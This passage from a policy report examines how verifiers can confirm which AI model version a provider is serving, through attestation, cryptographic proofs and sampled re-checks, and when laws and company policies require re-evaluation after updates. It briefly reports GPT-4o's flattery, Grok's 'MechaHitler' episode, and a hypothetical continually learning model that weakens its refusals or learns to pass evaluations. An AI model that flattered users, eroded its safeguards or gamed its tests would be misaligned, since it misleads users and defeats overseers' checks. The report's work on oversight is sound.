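The table shows how such a list might have changed when Anthropic added word limits to Claude Code's prompt on 16 April 2026 and removed them on 20 April. The four-character fingerprints are invented, and the example assumes that Anthropic changed nothing else during that period.

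| Component | 15 April | 16 April | 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8c1f | 8c1f | 8c1f |
| System prompt | 27be | e09d | 27be |
| Classifiers | 51a3 | 51a3 | 51a3 |
| Routing rules | f6d2 | f6d2 | f6d2 |
| Serving software | 0b94 | 0b94 | 0b94 |
| Hash of the whole list | 9d40 | 3b77 | 9d40 |

On 16 April, a verifier would have seen that only the prompt had changed, so a short test of the full system might have been enough. On 20 April, the whole list matched an earlier one, so the old results applied without a new test. The first premise of incremental reverification is that the verifier knows what changed, and the list provides that information.

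A plain hash doesn't hide a value that has few possibilities. If a classifier's threshold is set between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, anyone could find it by hashing all 101 possible values and comparing the results. The provider can prevent this by combining the threshold with a long random number before hashing and revealing that number only to the verifier. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal by an independent researcher, applies the same idea to a whole service. One public identifier commits the provider to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule without disclosing them.

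The host Replicate uses content hashes as version identifiers, which shows that hashing is practical in a commercial service. But customers have to trust Replicate to compute the hash correctly and to run the version it describes. They also can't tell from the hash what changed between versions. Abraham and Bucknall gave Replicate three out of four points in their rating of hosts, in which hosts lost points mainly for not fully disclosing changes such as quantisation.

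### Remote attestation

A signed list is still only the provider's word. With remote attestation, a chip signs the statement instead. The chip has a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. As *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains, the technique can prove that a program is running as expected to someone who cannot inspect the machine. It works as follows:

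1. When the protected area starts, the chip hashes the firmware and software that it loads. These hashes are called measurements. The loaded software then hashes the weights and other components before using them.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the other hashes and this number, which shows that the report is not an old recording.
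3. The verifier checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the hashes with those of approved versions.
4. The approved versions are in a public log to which the provider can add entries but from which it cannot delete any. It therefore cannot show one history to a verifier and another to everyone else.

The report also has to be tied to an encryption key that exists only inside the protected area. Otherwise the provider could present a report from a machine running the inspected model while a different machine answered the requests.

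Apple uses attestation and a public log in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends data only to servers that attest to running software in the log, and outsiders can inspect that software. The purpose is to protect users' data, and the log doesn't certify that any model is safe.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applied the technique to safety testing. An auditor loads encrypted tests into a protected machine and a developer loads an encrypted model, so neither sees the other's material. The machine runs the tests and publishes a signed result with the hashes of the model and the tests. When a customer later uses the model in another protected machine, each answer comes with a statement linking it to the model, the prompt and the audit result.

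The team built a prototype on Amazon's servers with a Llama model of 8 billion weights and tested it on 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of unprotected processor cores and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). Protection multiplied the cost by 2.2. The prototype cost 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it ran without one. The paper's summary gives the overhead over a GPU as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the unprotected processor. The researchers expect an overhead of about five times with GPUs that support protection, but they did not build that version.

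Memory limits also forced them to round the weights to 4 bits, and the model then answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on the GPU. Their protocol can certify that one model is a rounded copy of another, so a developer can present an audit of the copy as evidence about the original. But rounding can change which requests a model refuses, so someone still has to judge whether the audit's findings apply to the original.

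Developers have their own reasons to build such systems. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents them as a way to protect model weights and users' data. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a verification workshop, proving which version is running seems technically feasible with current methods and would also help companies detect tampering by insiders.

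### Whose chips a rival state would trust

Attestation is only as reliable as the hardware. Researchers have published attacks that extract secrets from side effects of a computation, interfere with the protected area, or make the chip misidentify which memory it is using. Schnabl and colleagues include the protected area's software in the measurements so that verifiers can reject versions with known flaws, but this helps less if the flaw is in the chip.

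Physical attacks matter more here than in ordinary cloud computing. A customer who rents a protected machine usually worries about a curious host or an intruder, but a treaty verifier has to consider that the provider itself may want to deceive it, and the provider has physical access to the machines. Anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could sign a false report about any software.

The verifier also has to trust the chip's maker. If a Chinese institute checked an American model on American GPUs, the signature would depend on keys and firmware from a company subject to American law. An American institute would face the same problem with Chinese chips. Song adds that attestation works only on particular GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a provider that serves one model on several kinds of hardware might be able to attest only some of its answers.

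Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, a protocol that lets protected areas on Intel and AMD chips verify each other without shared infrastructure. Both companies are American, though, so a rival state would gain little assurance from it.

Requiring one chip from each side would make deception harder, since a cheat would have to compromise both. But compromising either chip could leak the model. If each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, using two lowers the chance of a successful deception from 5% to 0.25% but raises the chance of a leak from 5% to 9.75%. The developer would bear the risk of a leak, and may refuse for that reason.

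### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a particular model produced an answer, without depending on anyone's hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, similar to a hash, and can then compute a proof for each answer. The method rewrites the model's computation as equations that hold only if every step is correct, and combines them so that a single wrong step will almost certainly make a random check fail. A hash of the provider's earlier messages determines the check, so the provider can't choose one that a wrong computation would pass. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing about the weights except that they match the commitment.

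In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds, over 13 minutes, for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 2,048 tokens. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports 92.5 seconds for a model with 32.5 billion weights and 4,096 tokens. To compare them, divide the time by the number of weights and tokens:

zkLLM: 803 / (13.0 billion × 2,048) = 30.2 trillionths of a second

Sable: 92.5 / (32.5 billion × 4,096) = 0.69 trillionths of a second

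Sable is about 43 times faster on this measure, partly because it ran on newer hardware and partly because its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. About 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits open-weight models. A proof covering 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Generating it takes 50 times as long as the computation it proves, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

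Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, hides the model's weights but not its architecture. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check. Proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, as Infobae reports in *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

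FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens a second comes from proving 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together in 223 seconds. Most of those tokens were input, and each proof in the main benchmark checked only one token that the model had generated. For a single request, *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method, gives a proving time of 58.8 seconds.

After an update to the weights, the provider needs about 39 minutes to compute a new commitment. Even if the weights changed every day, the utilisation for this step would be

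39 / 1,440 ≈ 0.03

compared with 28 for a full evaluation. Binding can therefore easily keep pace with any release schedule described so far.

The verifier needs proofs for only a random sample of answers. If it picks one answer in 1,000 after the provider has sent them all, an overhead of 72 times raises total GPU time by about 7%. By the rule of three, 300 successful proofs would give 95% confidence that the provider had substituted another model in no more than 1% of its answers. At Sable's price, those proofs would cost about $19.

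### Exact proofs and inexact arithmetic

These proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while ordinary servers use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of requests in a batch. When Anthropic's team scored 192 answers from an ordinary server, none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token, according to Ticong. This does not mean that the models were very different. Solberg cites tests in which the top choice of FlashProve's model differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts. At that rate, the chance that a 100-token answer matches throughout is

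(1 − 0.068)^100 ≈ 0.0009

if the differences are independent. An honest provider therefore could not prove its ordinary answers exactly. It would have to serve the whole-number version to everyone, and evaluators would have to test that version too, because their results on the original may not apply to it.

Solberg found that the whole-number version of the 32-billion-weight model generates text as fast as a standard 8-bit version when serving one user, and at 79% of its speed when serving 32 users. It is also 8.3% worse on a standard measure of predicting text. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, which excludes long tasks by agents. Anthropic has not announced plans to use it in its commercial services. Infobae adds that Attestable, a start-up, reports speeds of 53 to 77 tokens a second with a different model but has not published its code.

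Song tries to avoid the switch by leaving the server unchanged, recording its calculations and proving a random sample of them, with an allowance for rounding. By default, the method takes 105 samples from each of three pools. If half of a pool is wrong, the chance that all 105 samples miss the errors is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of getting a false proof accepted.

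A provider can skip slightly less than half of the work and still pass every time. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. The method is better suited to detecting a wholesale switch to a cheaper model than a subtle change. Hidden prompts are an exception because every proof checks them in full. Song's results are self-reported. The main proof took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

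### Re-running a sample of answers

A verifier that has the weights can check answers with far less computation by running the same text through its own copy of the model. Rounding is again a difficulty, because two machines running the same model correctly may get slightly different numbers.

*TOPLOC* (2025) handles this with a locality-sensitive hash, which, unlike a cryptographic hash, changes only slightly when its input changes slightly. The provider encodes the positions and sizes of the model's largest internal activations in a short proof. The verifier recomputes these values and compares each pair's exponents (order of magnitude) and mantissas (digits). The answer passes if few exponents differ and the average and median differences between mantissas are small.

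Another method, DiFR, also compares compressed activations. According to a summary by MATS, a research training programme, DiFR can distinguish a model rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after two output tokens. It can also re-run the original model with the provider's random seed. If the provider served that model, the outputs should match except where rounding errors change a close choice between two tokens.

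Checking is faster than answering because the verifier already has the text and can process all of it at once. Solberg's 32-billion-weight model takes about 19 seconds to generate 512 tokens but 1.3 seconds to read a 4,096-token prompt, so checking the prompt and answer together would take about 1.5 seconds.

The provider has to send its proof with each answer, before it knows which answers the verifier will check. The verifier also needs the hidden prompt and, for some methods, the random seed. Song points out that customers of a closed model never have all of this. A foreign institute could use these methods to check hosts of open-weight models. In Gao and colleagues' tests, some of these hosts deviated from the published weights. For closed models, someone with inside access, such as an embedded evaluator, would have to do the checking.

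*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, then reveals a randomly chosen path through them. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof. The verifier does not need its own copy of the model, but each check reveals some of the weights.

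| Method | Cost | What the verifier needs | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed component list | Negligible | The list | The provider |
| Remote attestation | 2.2 times the unprotected cost in one prototype | Signed reports and a log | The chip and its maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | 72 to 94 times normal GPU time per proven request | The commitment and the proof | The cryptography and its own checking software |
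| TOPLOC or DiFR | One pass over the text for each sampled answer | Weights and full text, sometimes the seed | Its own copy of the model |

For a rival state, the option in the third row is the most attractive, because the state can write or inspect the checking software itself. Errors are still possible, since FlashProve's team does not promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code all match, according to Help Net Security. The developer also faces a risk, because the time a proof takes might reveal something about the weights. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's suggestion that such proofs could help verify "compliance with AI pacing requirements".

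### What binding saves

Binding shows whether a version has changed, so it avoids needless retests and exposes silent updates. But every change a provider declares still needs a safety judgement.

A trustworthy record can prevent many expensive retests triggered by a monitor's false alarms, because the verifier can dismiss an alarm if the record shows the same components as before. When the host Parasail moved a model to new hardware in December 2025, such a record could have shown that the weights were the same, so the verifier would only have had to check whether the new machines gave the same results. The verifier would also notice a version missing from the log at the next check, whereas random inspections might take weeks to discover it.

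These proofs don't reduce the number of real changes that need reverification. Even with perfect binding, a single team would have fallen behind Anthropic's releases from June to September 2026, because all six were new models. Binding also wouldn't have stopped GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. OpenAI was serving exactly the version it had tested and approved, so every sycophantic answer would have come with a valid proof.

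A model's behaviour can change even if the record doesn't. The meme that led Grok 4 to call itself "MechaHitler" was on other people's websites, so no list of xAI's components would have included it. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits and consider the top two not yet feasible. The highest would rule out significant deception by the company. Binding would prevent a company from deceiving an auditor by substituting a different model, but the company could still mislead auditors about how it tested the model or what it found.

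## Rules on when an update must be reported or re-evaluated

A verifier can use proof of which model is running to detect that a provider has changed something, but that proof doesn't oblige the provider to test or announce the new version. Laws, voluntary codes and company policies create those obligations through triggers, which are conditions under which a developer must disclose a change or evaluate the system again. Most triggers apply only to "material" or "substantial" changes, and Abraham and Bucknall observe that the texts rarely set a clear threshold for either word.

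### Updates under the EU's Code of Practice

The Code's safety chapter sets out two levels of assessment, lighter and full. Throughout a model's life, signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their safety frameworks (Measure 1.2). A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development, a wider group of users, a larger inference budget or a new tool. The lighter evaluations need not meet the standards for full ones, including the 20-business-day standard. Depending on the results, and on monitoring and reports of serious incidents, the signatory broadens the assessment or begins a full one.

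In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. This rule gives a basis for incremental reverification, although the signatory decides which parts still apply.

The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. In the report, the signatory must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the reasoning has been materially undermined. Examples include further training, new tools, more inference compute, a change in how people use the model, and a serious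 incident or near miss. Better evaluation methods can also be grounds, so the report may need an update even if the model stays the same.

The deadline depends on the reason for the update:

- If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the full assessment and the new report before the change reaches the market.
- For other grounds, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of them.
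- For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the exemption described below applies.

A signatory must send the AI Office an updated report within five business days of approving it internally. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days if it sends an interim version first.

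For deliberate changes, the Code thus takes the safest of the three responses to an update: holding it back until testing is complete. Releases can still be frequent under this rule. If OpenAI treated every change to `chat-latest` as material and spent 28 days assessing each one, one team could keep up with changes arriving every 41 days on average, at a utilisation of 0.68. The rule's weakness is that the duty depends on what the developer has grounds to believe. A developer that expected as little from an update as OpenAI did from the April 2025 update to GPT-4o could conclude that its existing report was still sound.

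The chapter formally covers models rather than complete systems, but it also applies to some system-level changes. The Model Report must contain the system prompt, and the chapter lists new tools and larger inference budgets among the grounds for an update. Weakening a classifier would also count if the original reasoning relied on that classifier. A small prompt edit probably wouldn't, even though Grok's worst incident came from three lines of text.

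### The exemption for similarly safe models

If a model meets the Code's criteria for being "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model, its provider does not have to use outside evaluators before release, produce the six-monthly report, publish a summary, or give outside evaluators free access after release.

If the reference model later turns out to be less safe than the developer believed, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped. Anthropic replaced three models within 60 to 90 days of their release in 2026, so a model could be replaced well before that deadline and before anyone completes those steps.

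For models outside the exemption, access after release could be valuable to a verifier. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including its reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, a protection that resembles the safe harbour Abraham and Bucknall recommend. But the developer sets the criteria for selecting evaluators and can normally delay publication by up to 30 business days, or about six weeks, which is long enough for `chat-latest` to change again.

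According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that companies that sign and follow the Code comply with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must meet the Act's requirements by other means. CSET criticises the limited transparency, since developers must publish summaries of their reports only under narrow conditions. A verifier outside the EU may therefore never learn that a developer has updated its report.

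### Substantial modification and the compute threshold

The AI Act uses "substantial modification" mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 3 defines the term as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment. These rules do not apply yet, and a general-purpose model is not a high-risk system merely because it is powerful.

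The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a separate test for when one company modifies another's general-purpose model. That company takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵, far more than most fine-tuning requires.

This threshold determines who is responsible for an altered model, but not when the original developer must retest it, because the guidelines treat that developer's later training as part of the same model's life cycle. Abraham and Bucknall add that the threshold misses many changes at the deployment layer, such as editing a prompt, switching off a classifier or rerouting requests, which use no training computation. Even for training changes, the amount of computation is a poor guide, since brief fine-tuning can weaken a model's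 safeguards. The Joint Research Centre's measures of behaviour were an attempt to find a better one.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 share a basic design. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one (Mayer Brown, 2025). The law sets no minimum testing period, so a developer can publish the report on launch day.

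SB 53 largely leaves developers to decide which model changes are substantial enough to require a new report. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it makes that decision. Before the bill passed, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that it set no particular standards for the disclosures. Still, a large developer that breaks its own published rule risks a civil penalty. It must also publish material changes to the framework within 30 days and justify them. That requirement could expose unannounced revisions like those *Silent Revision* found in developers' safety frameworks.

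Illinois also requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the company complies with the Act and has adequate internal controls. At Anthropic's rate of release in summer 2026, about 16 new models would appear between audits. The audit could still be useful throughout the year if it showed that the company reliably applies its own test for substantial modification.

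The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but its duty to publish a framework starts in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

All three states also require reports of critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days for a report to its Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. These rules apply to grave events such as deaths, catastrophic harm or a dangerous loss of control. GPT-4o's flattery and the faults in Claude would probably not have qualified, so incident reporting is a poor substitute for reporting updates.

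### China's filing duties

China regulates AI services offered to the public, not just the models behind them. Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise the public must file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, including the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm and the provider's self-assessment. If this information changes, the provider has ten working days to update it. A retrained model could still fit the filed description, so the rule may not capture a change in its behaviour.

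A separate rule from 2018 requires a new security assessment when a provider adds relevant functions, or when new technology greatly increases a service's capacity to influence or mobilise the public. This could apply to a major upgrade, but the test concerns public opinion and social order. An update that made a model better at biology without changing the service's influence on the public might not require a new assessment.

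### Developers' own triggers

Some companies have set numerical triggers for re-evaluation. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computation. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

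Anthropic's rule measured growth since the last full assessment, so a series of small updates could together trigger a new one. If each update raised effective compute by 30%, five would bring it to 3.7 times the starting level and the sixth would pass the threshold. But neither number measures propensities or safeguards, and a company can abandon its rule. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with one based on periodic risk reports.

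OpenAI's April 2025 framework relied on judgement instead. It covered incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes in deployment that made an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable. This includes new features as well as new weights, but someone at OpenAI has to notice that the earlier report no longer applies.

| Rule | Legal status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | System-level changes |
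|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Risk reasoning materially undermined | Before release if deliberate, otherwise a reasonable time | AI Office | Covered if material |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Adopted, not yet applicable | Unplanned change to compliance, or a new purpose | Before the changed system enters use | Provider or outside assessor | Covered |
| Commission's compute threshold | Non-binding guidance | Modification above a third of original compute | Provider's duties begin | AI Office | Not covered |
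| California SB 53 | In force | New or substantially modified model | At or before release | Public | Unclear |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | New or substantially modified model | At or before release | Public | Unclear |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with duties starting in stages | New or substantially modified model, plus a yearly audit | At or before release | Public | Unclear |
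| China's algorithm filing | In force | Change in filed information | Ten working days | Cyberspace Administration | Covered if the filing changes |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Company policy | Earlier report no longer applicable | Before deployment | OpenAI's internal safety group | Covered if significant |

Few of these duties would give a foreign verifier timely notice of an ordinary change to a prompt or classifier. The EU and Chinese reports go mainly to the authorities, and the American reports are required only if the developer considers the change substantial.

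### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of other products already have to deal with software that changes after approval. In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in December 2022. A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications.
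2. A protocol for carrying them out, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several modifications might interact.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the modifications it describes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. Other significant changes still need a new application. Caption Health's software, which guides users through heart ultrasound scans, was an early example of a product authorised with such a plan, in 2020.

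Suppose a program detects bleeding in brain scans. The plan might let the maker retrain it on images from new scanners if the retrained program still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. An update that fails is not released to patients. Because the regulator has done most of its work before the update exists, the delay after each change is much shorter.

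UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to have their process for software updates certified. The certificate is valid for up to three years and shows that the manufacturer can identify, assess and document each update. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects any characteristic that the authorities approved, such as braking. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval or a new one. Otherwise, it records the change and releases the update. An identification number can link the software to the approval it affects. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the old version or enter a safe state.

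The vehicle rule is also part of a 1958 agreement under which member countries recognise each other's approvals, so they need not each retest every vehicle. Neither the United States nor China is a party to the agreement. Recognition also depends on common technical requirements, which general-purpose AI lacks.

### Whether this works for general-purpose models

The bleeding detector has one purpose, and it can make the same kinds of error before and after the update. A language model has no such limit on its uses. Narrow training can change its answers on unrelated subjects, and Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no way to bound these effects in advance. A plan that permitted "further training to improve coding", with pass marks only for coding, would not protect against a change in how the model responds to a suicidal user.

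Sorting updates by purpose, as the vehicle rule does, has a similar problem. Engineers can often separate a car's entertainment system from its brakes, but a language model uses the same weights to write poetry and to answer questions about toxins.

Advance approval is more promising for separate components if it depends on test results rather than the stated purpose of a change. For example, an evaluator could let a developer replace a classifier whenever the new one blocks all of 3,000 randomly selected attacks from an archive. Passing this test would put the miss rate for attacks of that kind below 0.1%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. A short round of new attacks would guard against weaknesses that the archive doesn't cover. Advance approval for prompt edits could require the two-day whole-system test described earlier.

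For new weights, a plan could set the tests and pass marks in advance, but a prediction of the results could not safely replace running the tests. The plan would still save time because nobody would have to negotiate the method after each release, and it would stop a developer from lowering the standard after a disappointing result.

The FDA can keep a device off the market, so its maker benefits greatly from not having to file a new application. The three American state laws require disclosure, not prior approval, so a similar plan would benefit developers much less.

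### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence:

- A capability trigger requires a full re-evaluation. It applies if scores on a set of benchmarks shift beyond a threshold, if refusals change significantly on a fixed safety test, or if the system gains a dangerous capability it didn't have before.
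- A drift trigger requires the developer to update its documentation. It applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts have changed by more than a calibrated amount.
- A component trigger requires an entry in a log within a fixed period. It applies to any change in system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, inference budgets or tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens.

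The component trigger would fill the largest gap in the existing rules because it does not require anyone to judge whether an update is important. The burden would be light, since a developer that edited its prompt every two weeks would add 26 entries a year.

Unintended changes are harder to log because the developer may not know about them. Drift monitoring might have detected the misrouted Claude requests of August 2025 once there were enough of them. An outsider can also apply the drift trigger through an ordinary API, but the component trigger depends on the developer's honesty or on the kind of binding described above.

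GPT-4o's flattery exposes a weakness in the proposal. The flattery might have activated only the drift trigger, which requires new documentation rather than a new safety evaluation, because it was not a new capability and involved no reported change in refusals. A severe shift in propensities should therefore lead to re-evaluation too, but the regulator would first have to decide which propensities matter.

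Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that such choices are partly value judgements and offer their thresholds only as illustrations. They also warn that developers may optimise for the fixed tests while behaviour changes elsewhere. Rotating the tests or giving trusted outsiders secret ones would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. The proposal works best for hosted services, because the developer of an open-weight model can't log changes that other people make to their copies.

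### From single audits to continuous verification

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor can conclude and how much the auditor has to take on trust from the company. Their January 2026 estimates of cost and readiness are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | Several versions through an API, with classifiers on or off | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
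| AAL-2 | At least months | Some internal model data, records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access and extensive continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full access, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit relies heavily on the company's statements, and its conclusions soon go out of date. At AAL-2, the auditor confirms that the system it examines is the one in service and repeats some of the company's own tests. At AAL-3, certification automatically weakens after a material change. AAL-4 assumes that the company may be trying to deceive its auditors, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it for uses such as verifying a US-China agreement.

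When models are released quickly, continuous assurance may cost no more than repeated single audits. At the summer's rate, Anthropic would release sixteen new models a year, and an AAL-1 audit of each would cost $4.8 million to $9.6 million in total. AAL-3 is estimated to cost about the same and would also cover changes between releases. An AAL-2 audit of each model would be impractical, because it takes months and a new model arrived every 22 days on average. An AAL-2 audit makes more sense if it covers the company's practices and several models at once.

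The levels leave open what should trigger recertification. Brundage and colleagues note that information security and aviation already have certificates that stay valid only while certain conditions hold, but AI has no agreed measure of how large a change should require recertification. They want companies to tell auditors about upcoming changes, and auditors to avoid overreacting to them. If every prompt edit suspended a certificate, users would soon ignore the suspensions.

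Companies may also resist giving outsiders years of access to weights and internal communications. Qualified auditors are scarce, and those who depend on a company for future work may hesitate to suspend its certificate. AAL-4 would probably require governments to take part, and might require teams from more than one country. A foreign state could then join the verification instead of relying on a report from the developer's chosen auditor.

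### Models that learn during deployment

All these rules assume that an update is a discrete event. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models whose weights change as people use them, a process called continual learning. This differs from remembering a user's name, which a chatbot can do without changing its weights. Continual learning has not reached frontier models on a large scale, but users and businesses have reasons to want it. For example, a coding assistant could learn a team's conventions and stop repeating mistakes the team had corrected.

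The same process could gradually erode safeguards without an engineer releasing an update or an attacker being involved. Suppose users often object to refusals by explaining that they are security professionals, and most are telling the truth. A model that learns from user satisfaction may start giving way whenever someone objects.

With no gap between updates, the formula for utilisation no longer works. A verifier can instead ask how long a result stays valid. If a test leaves a margin m between the measured risk and the acceptable limit, and the risk rises by at most r a day, then

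validity = m / r

For example, if a model complies with 2% of a set of harmful requests, the limit is 5%, and the rate rises by at most 0.05 percentage points a day, the result is valid for 60 days. If the test takes 28 days, 32 days remain when the report appears. One team testing continuously would deliver a report every 28 days, just often enough to keep the model covered. If the drift were twice as fast, each report would be valid for only two days after it appeared, and the model would be covered only 7% of the time.

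The calculation depends on knowing r, and nobody can yet guarantee a limit on how fast behaviour will change. As with a series of small updates, the model has to be compared with the version that evaluators tested, not with the previous day's version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore suggests drift bounds, which would require re-evaluation when a model moves too far from its tested state. It also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model has learned and separating the parts that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn. None of these ideas is fully developed. Monitoring the model's internal mechanisms for refusal might give an earlier warning than testing its answers, but researchers don't yet have mature methods for tracking these mechanisms as they change.

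Under the AI Act, when a high-risk system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. For a narrow system with measurable limits, this is much like an FDA change plan, but the provider of a general-purpose model would again have to predict effects that nobody knows how to bound.

Testing may also alter a model that learns during use, because it could learn from the evaluation and get better at passing. Evaluators would need a frozen copy that does not learn from their prompts. Providers could also use freezing to create distinct updates that rules could cover. A provider could let a separate copy learn for a week, freeze and test it, and only then put it into service. Users would wait longer for improvements, but each weekly version would have a date, an identifier and a point at which a reporting or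 re-evaluation trigger could apply.
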